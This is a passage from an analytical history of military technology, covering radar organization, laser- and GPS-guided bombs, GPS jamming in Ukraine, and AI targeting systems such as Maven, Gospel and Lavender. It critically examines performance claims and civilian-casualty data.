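That was more warning than British controllers usually had. The army had a radar station, a telephone line and a room with a plotting table, but it did not yet have people who could identify a track and order fighters to take off. The lieutenant's guess was reasonable given what he knew, but the British system was designed so that no one had to make such a guess alone.

Eight months later the navy suffered a similar failure at sea. On the night of 8 August 1942, Allied warships were guarding a landing force near Savo Island, in the Solomon Islands. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, 14 of the 23 ships had radar that could detect other ships. The Japanese relied on lookouts with night optics, but they still surprised the Allies and sank four cruisers, killing more than 1,000 sailors. The equipment was partly to blame, because echoes from nearby islands cluttered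 the screens. But the Allied captains also had no agreed way to share what their radars showed or to act on it in the dark.

On most ships at that time, radar operators reported to a bridge that also received reports from lookouts, radios and other ships. The captain had to combine these in his head, often under fire. In late 1942 the Pacific Fleet ordered its ships to set up what became the *Combat Information Center*, a room where sailors plotted every report on one chart, worked out which contacts were hostile and passed a single picture to the captain and the gunners. It did for a ship what the filter room and operations room did for the British. On carriers, the crew in this room also directed the fighters.

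In August 1943, at Vela Gulf in the Solomons, Commander Frederick Moosbrugger's destroyers used new tactics built around radar and sank three of four Japanese destroyers. One battle cannot show how much of the improvement since Savo came from the new rooms, the new tactics or a year of hard experience. But the way crews used radar had changed much more than the radar itself.

### Does "dismissed" describe radar?

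According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, navy leaders dismissed the 1922 discovery as "a wild dream with practically no chance of real success", a quotation it takes from a 1998 biography of a naval officer. Allison, who searched the bureau's records, found no reply to Taylor's letter and no record that anyone discussed it. Stanford Hooper, who ran the bureau's radio division, later said that no existing tube could generate short enough waves for a practical set. Allison thinks not pursuing the discovery may even have helped, since a crude early radar might have made the navy reluctant to pay for a better one.

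The bureau is harder to defend after 1930, when it had detailed results and still gave the work almost no support. Hooper later admitted that he and his colleagues had not seen radar's importance. The bureau neglected the work more than it ridiculed it, and did so during the worst years of the Depression, when it could hardly afford to equip its new ships.

British experts also erred in 1928, when a government committee of scientific advisers called sound detection the only method with "any hope of success". But they had no radar proposal to reject, and when one arrived, their successors tested it within two weeks. So at most one American bureau wrongly dismissed radar, for about five years. That neglect did the United States less visible harm than one might expect, because its forces had radar at both Pearl Harbor and Savo Island. Putting the sets into service before organizing the people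 who would use them did more harm.

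## Did combat settle the argument over guided bombs?

Guided bombs succeeded in combat decades before the US Air Force made them its main weapon, which it did only after the Gulf War of 1991. German aircraft sank a battleship with them in 1943, and in 1972 American aircraft used them to wreck a bridge that had survived seven years of attacks. By contrast, a single demonstration won over the US Navy's radio bureau within two days.

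### From radio control to the laser

An ordinary bomb can't change course after release. As the General Board pointed out, the 28-second fall gave a ship time to turn away. A guided bomb has movable fins that let a person or a device correct its path on the way down.

In September 1943, fifteen German bombers attacked Italian warships sailing to surrender to the Allies. Each carried one Fritz X, a heavy bomb that an operator in the aircraft steered by radio while watching it fall. According to Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, two of the bombs hit and sank the battleship *Roma*, and another damaged a second battleship. Three of the fifteen bombs hit, whereas ordinary bombs dropped in level flight almost never hit maneuvering ships.

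The American Azon bomb of 1944 was simpler. Its name stands for "azimuth only", because the operator could steer it left and right but could not change its range. The US Navy's Bat carried its own radar and sank several Japanese ships near Borneo in 1945. Watts thinks none of these weapons greatly influenced the war, since air forces used so few of them. In Korea, American bombers dropped 30 radio-guided Tarzons, each weighing about 12,000 pounds, and missed by an average of 273 feet. The Tarzon could devastate a bridge, but it was so unstable that it endangered its own crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010).

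Nuclear weapons then removed much of the reason to keep developing guided bombs. In 1948 the Air Force's standard for bombing by radar allowed half the bombs to miss by more than 3,000 feet, an error that matters much less with an atomic bomb. In Airman Magazine's *Forward From Vietnam*, a retired Air Force historian said the service went into Vietnam with "an almost total focus on potential nuclear warfare" against the Soviet Union. The Air Force's only guided missiles for attacking the ground in 1965 were the Bullpup, which pilots steered with a joystick, and the Shrike, which homed in on enemy radars.

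That year Colonel Joseph Davis, at the Air Force's weapons test base in Florida, wanted a bomb that would routinely land within 30 feet of its target. Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments, offered to build a dozen laser guidance kits that bolted onto standard bombs for $99,000. One aircraft circled the target while a crew member kept a laser beam on it, and the reflected light spread upward in a cone about a mile wide at bombing height. A second aircraft dropped its bomb into the cone. A sensor in the bomb's nose detected the light, and the fins flicked back and forth to keep the light centered until impact, about 30 seconds later.

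A rival company's kit did better in its first drops than Texas Instruments' kit but cost three times as much. Texas Instruments could afford eight tests to its rival's four, and it improved its design until it was the more accurate of the two.

### How accuracy changes the number of bombs

The usual measure of accuracy is *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter in a bell curve, equally in every direction, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aim point is:

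P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, as the definition requires.

Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 meters of its target to destroy it. If half the bombs land within 100 meters of the target (a circular error probable, or CEP, of 100 meters), each bomb has only a 0.7 percent chance of destroying it. An air force would have to drop about 333 bombs to have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. With a CEP of 10 meters, it would need four. The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the CEP, so making a bomb ten times as accurate reduces that number almost a hundredfold.

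The next table applies the formula to the average accuracies that Air & Space Forces Magazine gives for American bombing.

| Bombing | CEP | Chance that one bomb lands within 10 meters | Bombs for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 1943 | 1,200 feet (366 m) | 0.05% | about 4,400 |
| Unguided, early in the Vietnam War | 420 feet (128 m) | 0.4% | about 545 |
| Laser-guided 2,000-pound bombs, 1968 trial | 20 feet (6 m) | 85% | 2 |
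| Laser-guided, 1991 | 10 feet (3 m) | over 99% | 1 |

The formula makes guided bombs look slightly better than they are, because a laser-guided bomb usually either homes in or misses by a long way, so its misses do not follow a bell curve. In 1969 American crews dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version, and 61 percent scored direct hits. At that rate, a 90 percent chance of a direct hit takes three bombs. That is still far fewer than 545, and dropping fewer bombs also means less time over enemy guns.

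### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

The railway and highway bridge at Thanh Hoa, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried most of the supplies that North Vietnam sent south. It was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide, and its two steel spans met on a massive concrete pier in the middle of the river.

On 3 April 1965, 31 American fighter-bombers attacked the bridge, half with Bullpup missiles and half with 750-pound unguided bombs. Neither did any serious damage. One pilot said that the Bullpups, which had 250-pound warheads, "bounced off". The next day 46 aircraft dropped about 300 bombs, and the bridge stayed up. Transport aircraft later dropped large mines into the river to float down against it, also with little effect. By the end of March 1968, when President Johnson stopped the bombing in that part of North Vietnam, American aircraft had flown about 870 sorties (individual flights) against the bridge,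 and eleven aircraft had been lost. The bridge had become "a major symbol of resistance", according to Air University, the US Air Force's center for officer education.

The first combat trial of laser-guided bombs began two months after Johnson's order. For four years crews could use the bombs mainly in Laos and South Vietnam, where few targets needed them.

American aircraft returned to North Vietnam after it invaded the South in the spring of 1972. Clouds blocked the lasers on 27 April, but five television-guided bombs closed the bridge to traffic without bringing down a span. The sky was clear on 13 May, and fourteen aircraft dropped 24 laser-guided bombs, by Watts's count, knocking the western span off its support. *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972), an Associated Press report in Pacific Stars and Stripes, said that the attackers lost no aircraft. It also put the earlier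 losses at 30, almost three times the usual figure, which exaggerated the contrast.

| | 1965–68 | 13 May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | about 870 | 14 |
| Aircraft lost | 11 | 0 |
| Result | Brief closures | Closed to trains for the rest of the year |

The bridge fell to bombs that were both heavy and accurate. Nine of the laser-guided bombs weighed 3,000 pounds, four times as much as the bombs of April 1965, and the attackers also dropped 48 unguided bombs. The Bullpup had been guided too, but it failed because its warhead was small.

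In the first three months of the campaign, the Air Force destroyed more than 100 bridges with guided weapons. It also attacked targets that commanders had previously ruled out. In June, crews hit the three generators of a hydroelectric plant on an earthen dam and left the dam intact.

After 1972 no informed officer could doubt that laser-guided bombs worked in clear weather, but officers could still argue about whether the bombs would matter in the next war. North Vietnamese crews soon had trucks crossing at Thanh Hoa again, and American aircraft had to go back to bomb the crossing. The bombing helped defeat the 1972 invasion, but North Vietnam won the war three years later.

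### Why the Air Force waited nineteen years

General John Vogt commanded the American air campaign of 1972. That July he called the laser-guided bomb "a far superior weapon system" to the television-guided one. Three years later, as commander of the Air Force in Europe, he warned against expecting too much of it. A laser cannot shine through cloud, and Vogt said that Europe had either darkness or extremely bad weather for nine months of the year. During the eleven days of bombing around Hanoi in December 1972, he had been able to use laser-guided bombs for only one eight-hour period.

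These were good reasons to doubt the 1972 version in a European war. Watts accepts them but faults Vogt for dwelling on the limitations instead of looking for ways around them. One alternative, inertial guidance, already existed in outline. An inertial guidance unit measures a bomb's own movements and needs no view of the target, so it works in cloud. In 1987 the Air Force paid two companies $4.9 million to demonstrate inertial kits that would land a bomb within about 30 meters. A test drop in early 1989 succeeded, but neither the Air Force nor the Navy turned the kits into a weapon until after the Gulf War. Weather therefore explains the services' hesitation over lasers but not their slowness to try something else.

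Shortages also held the bombs back. Around Hanoi, where circling a target was extremely dangerous, crews needed a laser mounted in a swiveling pod so that the aircraft could dodge. Vogt had six such pods in the spring of 1972 and lost two of them in July. The bombs cost only about $4,000 each, compared with an average of $17,000 for television-guided ones, but the equipment to aim them was expensive. By 1999 a targeting pod that worked at night cost $3.2 million. The next generation of bombs, which pilots could release from very low altitude, also cost more, and in 1985 the secretary of the Air Force ended production after the service had bought less than a tenth of the number planned.

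Watts, who served in the Air Force and later helped run its official study of the Gulf War, puts most of the blame on the beliefs of fighter pilots. In the 1960s and 1970s, a pilot's standing in the squadron depended largely on skill at dive bombing, and guided bombs made that skill less valuable. Pilots also identified with their planes more than with the bombs they dropped, so generals preferred to spend money on new planes.

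The F-16 fighter's computer showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and F-16s did so well in bombing contests that many officers thought a smart aircraft with a cheap bomb was nearly as good as a smart bomb. The contests were misleading because pilots released their bombs from low altitude. In a 45-degree dive, the computer's typical error would put a bomb about 25 feet off if the pilot released it at 3,500 feet. Over Iraq in 1991, pilots stayed high to avoid guns and small missiles, and from 18,000 feet the same error would put the bomb 127 feet off. If those distances are treated as CEPs (the radius within which half the bombs land), a target that needs two bombs from the lower altitude needs 50 from the higher one.

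Some people outside the services doubted guided weapons for other reasons. In the 1980s a loose group of analysts, officers, journalists and politicians became known as the military reformers. They included Pierre Sprey, a former Pentagon analyst who had helped shape the F-16, and Senator Gary Hart. They argued that the weapons the Pentagon was buying were too complicated to keep working, were too expensive to buy in useful numbers, and would disappoint in a real war. They wanted larger numbers of simpler weapons, and more realistic tests.

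Vietnam had given the reformers good evidence against guided missiles. American crews fired more than 600 Sparrow radar-guided missiles at enemy aircraft, and fewer than one in ten scored a kill. The early Sparrow's vacuum tubes and hand-soldered connections broke down constantly, especially on aircraft carriers. Engineers began replacing them with solid-state circuits in 1976, and by 1991 the missile worked well. Reformers who judged guided missiles by the Vietnam-era Sparrow were right about that missile but underestimated how much the technology would improve. Their case also applied poorly to the laser-guided bomb, which was an ordinary bomb with a cheap guidance kit and had worked from its first trial.

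Resisting guidance was sometimes right. In the 1960s the US Army developed Shillelagh, a guided missile that tanks could fire at other tanks, but it later went back to guns. A modern tank shell covers 3,000 meters in about two seconds, too little time for another tank to get out of the way, so guidance would have almost nothing to correct. In 1991 American tank guns were deadly at that range. The same reasoning explains why submarine crews adopted guided torpedoes in the 1940s. A torpedo takes minutes to arrive, and a submerged target can turn, dive or climb in the meantime.

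Some civilians in the Pentagon were more interested in guided weapons than the Air Force was. Lin describes these weapons as part of a wider effort in the 1970s and 1980s to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies with better technology, without having to threaten nuclear war. This work alarmed Marshal Ogarkov. By then, according to Watts, the Pentagon's research agencies and the Soviet General Staff were thinking harder about guided weapons than the Air Force, which had used them.

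### What the Gulf War proved, and what auditors found

In 1991 the American air commander had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and guide laser bombs to them, compared with Vogt's six pods. A small planning group that believed in guided weapons built the campaign around them. Laser-guided bombs broke open concrete aircraft shelters that most observers had thought nearly invulnerable to bombing, and smaller ones destroyed individual tanks dug into the sand.

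Krepinevich noted that American forces had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in 1972 as in 1991, but Watts writes that the Air Force committed itself to guided weapons after the 1991 war and stayed committed to them. Iraq's open desert helped, but the bombs were still vulnerable to bad weather. On the second day of the war, 22 of the 42 laser-guided bombs that stealth bombers dropped missed because of it. A bigger reason for the Air Force's change may be that the bombs contributed to a quick victory in 1991 that was widely watched on television, while their success in 1972 came during a war that most officers wanted to forget.

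The Navy took even longer. Its carriers had little room for guided bombs, and its pilots had practiced little with lasers. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, from October 2001, Navy aircraft missed with about half the laser-guided bombs they dropped on air defense targets.

After the Gulf War, the Pentagon and the manufacturers made claims about guided weapons that the evidence did not support. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared these claims with combat records in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). GAO reported that the F-117 stealth bomber had hit its targets with between 41 and 60 percent of its bombs, not the 80 percent that the Air Force had announced. The claim that one laser-guided bomb would destroy one target was also wrong. Coalition aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones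 on each target they destroyed, though many of these targets were whole sites with several buildings. Sensors that the Pentagon had called suitable for all weather worked poorly in cloud, smoke, dust and humidity, the same weakness Vogt had described in 1975.

The dispute over the F-117's hit rate never quite ended, and Watts still put the rate at 80 percent ten years later. The dispute matters more for deciding whether to buy the aircraft than for judging whether guidance changed bombing. A 90 percent chance of at least one hit requires two bombs at an 80 percent hit rate and three to five across GAO's range, compared with hundreds early in the Vietnam War. GAO itself called the F-117's performance highly effective and said these weapons had contributed to perhaps the most successful American war of the century.

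In 1996 the political scientist Stephen Biddle raised a more basic objection to the widely held view that technology explained why American forces lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. He pointed out that some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had survived weeks of bombing with much of their armor and had stood and fought, yet lost just as badly as the rest. He blamed their mistakes. Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand stopped nothing and showed where the tanks were. They had also posted few lookouts, so the American attack surprised them.

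Biddle then drew on computer simulations of one of these battles, in which American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their errors, and also if the Americans lost their heat-sensing gun sights. He concluded that advanced weapons make an enemy's mistakes far more damaging than older weapons did, but that a skilled enemy would have suffered much less. His argument is mostly about tanks in a ground battle, so it does not show that bombs would have missed a better army's bridges or aircraft shelters. But it weakens any prediction that the same weapons would defeat a more competent enemy with equally few losses.

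### Satellites instead of lasers

The Air Force addressed the weather problem with the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), another kit that bolts onto an ordinary bomb. It combines inertial guidance with the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. The crew gives the bomb a set of coordinates, so nobody has to see the target.

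The Pentagon had ordered the Air Force to build a single satellite navigation system, later called GPS, in 1973, partly for "precision weapon delivery". Support for it was uncertain for years. The Air Force had to pay for something that every service would use, and around 1980 the Pentagon cut the budget and reduced the planned number of satellites from 24 to 18, though it later restored the number to 24. By 1995 the system had cost more than $8.3 billion. In 1980, the cheap kit that would give GPS its largest effect on bombing did not exist yet, so an official who compared the system's cost with its benefit to navigators could easily have called it an incremental improvement.

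JDAM was first used in combat over Serbia in 1999, 26 years after the Pentagon's order. Its designers had aimed for a CEP of 13 meters, and B-2 bombers achieved about four. In March 2003 a three-day sandstorm covered much of Iraq, and many Iraqi commanders seem to have assumed it would protect them. American radar aircraft tracked their tanks through the dust, and bombers destroyed them with JDAMs. By 2005 the services had bought more than 105,000 kits at an average of about $21,000 each.

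| War | Guided share of air-delivered munitions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8%, or "less than 10 percent" | Air & Space Forces Magazine; US Air Force |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 35% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | US Air Force |

The U.S. Air Force gave the "less than 10 percent" figure when the 2003 campaign began. Its official tally for that campaign, in *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), lists 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided munitions.

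The guided share rose between 1991 and 2003 mainly because American forces dropped far fewer unguided weapons. They had already used more than 17,000 guided munitions in 1991. If those were 8 percent of the total, they also dropped nearly 200,000 unguided ones. By 2003, the number of guided weapons had risen by about a sixth, while the number of unguided ones had fallen by roughly 95 percent. The two wars involved different targets, but the comparison fits the arithmetic of CEP, because an air force with accurate bombs needs far fewer of them.

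Once bombs reliably hit where they are aimed, the success of an attack depends much more on knowing where to aim. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. On 7 April 2003 American officials heard that Saddam Hussein was meeting his advisers in a Baghdad bunker. Within 47 minutes they had checked the report, worked out the coordinates and passed them to a bomber, which had destroyed the buildings with four JDAMs. Saddam survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. In both cases the bombs hit where they were aimed. Watts concludes that guided weapons are only as good as the network that supplies their targets, much as British fighters in 1940 depended on the filter room.

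### Jamming in Ukraine

Watts also noted in 2007 that the United States had never fought an enemy with comparable guided weapons and networks. Ukraine has used American guided weapons against an army well equipped to disrupt them.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out with radio noise on the same frequency. A more sophisticated transmitter can send false signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position. When a JDAM loses the GPS signal, it uses inertial guidance alone. The official specification then allows a CEP of 30 meters instead of 13, so a 90 percent chance of landing at least one bomb within 10 meters of the target takes 30 bombs instead of six. Watts reported that bombs that lost the signal after release were more accurate than this in practice. But inertial errors grow with time,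 so a winged bomb that glides for minutes will drift farther than one that falls for 30 seconds.

Russian jamming sharply reduced the accuracy of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 percent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Within six weeks, that had fallen to 6 percent. A Ukrainian gun crew that had needed two shells for a 90 percent chance of a hit now needed 38. At the 2006 price Watts gives, about $47,600 per shell, the cost of that chance rose from roughly $95,000 to $1.8 million.

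Patt's figures cover one weapon in one period, and both armies have changed their equipment since. American manufacturers have modified JDAMs to resist jamming, and the United States has ordered seekers that let the bombs home in on the jammers. Other developers are adding cameras and AI software that recognizes the target. Ukraine can also fall back on laser guidance, which doesn't use satellites and so can't be jammed this way. But laser guidance again requires clear air and someone close enough to keep a beam on the target.

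## What military AI has shown in trials and in war

A drone that recognizes its target through a camera does not need a satellite signal, a laser beam or, in the last seconds, a pilot. Ukraine and Russia have used such drones in battle, and American and Israeli headquarters have used AI to help choose targets for much larger weapons. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that make these systems or the officers who use them, and it seldom separates the effect of AI from the effect of having more drones, data or bombs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) suggests specifying for each system, among other things, whether the software advises people, recommends an action or carries it out.

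### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A small attack drone's radio link to its pilot is often weakest just before impact, when the drone drops low and comes close to the enemy's jammers. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot picks a target while the link still works, and a computer on the drone follows the target's image and steers the rest of the way. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), longer-range drones can navigate without GPS, using software that compares the roads, rivers and landforms below with stored satellite pictures.

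The best-known estimate of the benefit of AI guidance comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Bondar estimated that drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time when a pilot steers them all the way and 70 to 80 percent of the time when they have AI guidance. At those rates, a 90 percent chance of at least one hit requires 11 to 22 drones without AI guidance but only two with it.

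This was not a controlled comparison. Skilled units may get the guided drones first, or units may save them for places where jamming makes ordinary drones useless. The baseline is also uncertain. The Royal United Services Institute's figures for 2024 imply that 20 to 40 percent of ordinary drones reached their targets, which would make the improvement roughly two- to fourfold, still a large gain for a small computer and some software.

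Claims about the total effect of AI guidance often combine gains from better guidance with gains from having more weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, that Ukraine hoped to raise this to half, and that each guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit as an unguided one. It called the plan "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones in a fleet hit three or four times as often, the fleet scores only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. A twelvefold increase would also require about five or six times as many drones.

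The same caution applies to a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, that drones now carry out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure shows how much Ukraine depends on drones, but it includes drones that pilots steer by hand.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify targets and people to retrain the software for new conditions. AI guidance has spread quickly since then. The military news site Trench Art reports that it came into large-scale use on small drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026. A defense source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometers, and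 that most of their strikes used AI guidance.

Even so, Hornets are a small share of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine builds about four million drones a year, so its output over three months is roughly a hundred times the number of Hornets. The source told Janes how many Hornets were used, but not how many hit their targets.

Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 percent for its Lancet attack drone by mid-2024. Branko Ruzic, a defense analyst, cites the figure in an Army War College article and notes that secrecy limits how well anyone can check for failures. Independent trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes, but they can count only attacks that somebody filmed and published. There is also no comparable hit rate for Lancets without target recognition. Many of the improvements Ruzic lists, such as better antennas, larger warheads and clearer video, have little to do with AI.

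The United States has had less success. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that automatic target recognition had not worked well on the American drones she investigated. The Pentagon adapted Maven's image-recognition software to spot Chinese warships from a drone, and in tests it sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer. But engineers struggled to fit it to many different drones, the software arrived late, and some companies preferred their own.

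### Countermeasures within months

Terminal guidance is a response to jamming. Jamming the pilot's radio does little to a drone that has already locked on, so the defender must hide the target, confuse the camera or shoot the drone down.

Ukraine first relied on heavy machine guns, jammers and missiles to stop the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. In August 2025 it began to use interceptor drones with human pilots, and by November some interceptors used AI to guide the final part of their attacks. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that the AI-guided interceptors had made dozens of successful strikes by June 2026. That is a small number for seven months of war, but Ukraine added the AI guidance only about three months after it began to use piloted interceptors.

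Russia also uses faster, jet-powered drones. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander in chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80 percent of them (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the other 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". His figure does not show how much AI contributed. Ruzic writes that Russian engineers can field a modification within weeks of noticing a Ukrainian radar signal. Russian specialists have also taken apart captured Bumblebees, AI-guided drones that Eric Schmidt funds.

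The Excalibur shell lost most of its accuracy within six weeks, so a hit rate from one season may be wrong by the next. No one has published comparable figures over time for AI-guided drones.

### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how officers use it to carry out a strike. The system puts data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. An officer reviews the marked target. The system then ranks the available aircraft and launchers by time, distance and fuel, and the officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

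In exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, and colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise.

This comparison did not test the same team with and without Maven. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 team faced a real enemy and used computers and networks two decades older. Probasco left out most operational details because the system is in use, so outsiders cannot check what "matched" means.

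Much of the saving probably came from bringing the data together. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If a system collected all the data but didn't speed up the analysis, the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis without any AI. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

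Probasco thinks building the system was perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one. At least 21 companies contributed, and the corps worked in 90-day cycles that each ended in an exercise, so soldiers could change their methods and the software together. When bad weather made the image recognition less accurate, the soldiers told the developers, who improved it.

The claim that language models brought a fivefold gain comes from one unnamed official at the agency that managed Maven's image recognition. Manson says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Anthropic's Claude from their military products. The Pentagon could find out how much the model had contributed by measuring how fast teams worked before and after the change.

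### How often Maven is right

Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human observers had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project.

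Software can be wrong that often and still save time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite picture shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. The software correctly flags nine of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles, or about 50. An analyst then has to check 59 vehicles instead of 1,000. Only about 15 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers, so it would be dangerous for the analyst to stop checking them.

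Accuracy also depends heavily on location. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*. Early in the war in Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off also caused errors. Developers retrained the software on new pictures, sometimes overnight, but one model could need 10,000 labeled images. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. These figures are several years old, and the current software is probably better. But no comparable error rates are public for the version American forces used against Iran.

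It is also unclear how carefully people check the results. The 18th Airborne Corps passed up to 267 possible targets a day to Ukraine, and one officer described rapidly approving the software's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders want to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a team of 20 split those equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What limited the bombing of Iran

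The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the result "magic on the battlefield" and credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

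Manson's rough figure of 6,000 for the first ten days makes it possible to see how the pace changed.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | about 5,000 | 560 |
| Days 11–38 | about 7,000 | 250 |

If Maven could process the 5,000 targets a day that Steckler reports, the campaign used only about 7 percent of that capacity on average. Something other than target processing must then have limited the pace of the bombing, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could support that kind of bombing for months or years.

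The claim of a tenfold increase also needs a better baseline. American forces used about 29,000 air-delivered munitions in the 2003 campaign in Iraq, without Maven. They may have used several on one target, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they could probably strike hundreds of targets a day before AI. Maven may have had more effect on how many people the work required and how quickly they could strike targets that moved.

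The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. That is good evidence that staff find it useful, but not that it helps win wars. No one has published a comparison of how much military damage similar campaigns did with and without it.

### Civilian deaths

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had spared civilians, though its supporters often say that better recognition will. The investigation, a joint project with the monitoring group Airwars, looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. In the two years before, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny,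 2026), a summary of the investigation.

Most of that rise came from an increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths occurred because deaths per strike rose by about a third. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so these figures cannot show whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

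One strike shows how a correct detection by software can still lead to a wrong decision. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

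The worst known error of the Iran war seems to have come from old data. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026). Sources told CNN that officials had ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A chatbot apparently played no decisive part, although early reports blamed one, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. By July the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to AP News (2026).

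### Israeli targeting in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to attack. The Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) includes an estimate that Gospel works "at least 50 times faster" than human analysts. The estimate goes back to Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who told NPR in 2023 that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel could suggest 200 in 10 to 12 days. Mimran compared the number of suggestions, not how many were correct.

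The only public error rate for Israeli targeting software is for another system, Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine in 2024 that it had marked up to 37,000 people. They said the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence.

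Israel's wide bombing of Gaza also depended on a large supply of bombs and on how many civilian deaths its commanders were willing to accept. Faster target suggestions made the pace of bombing easier to keep up, but they do not explain why commanders wanted that pace.

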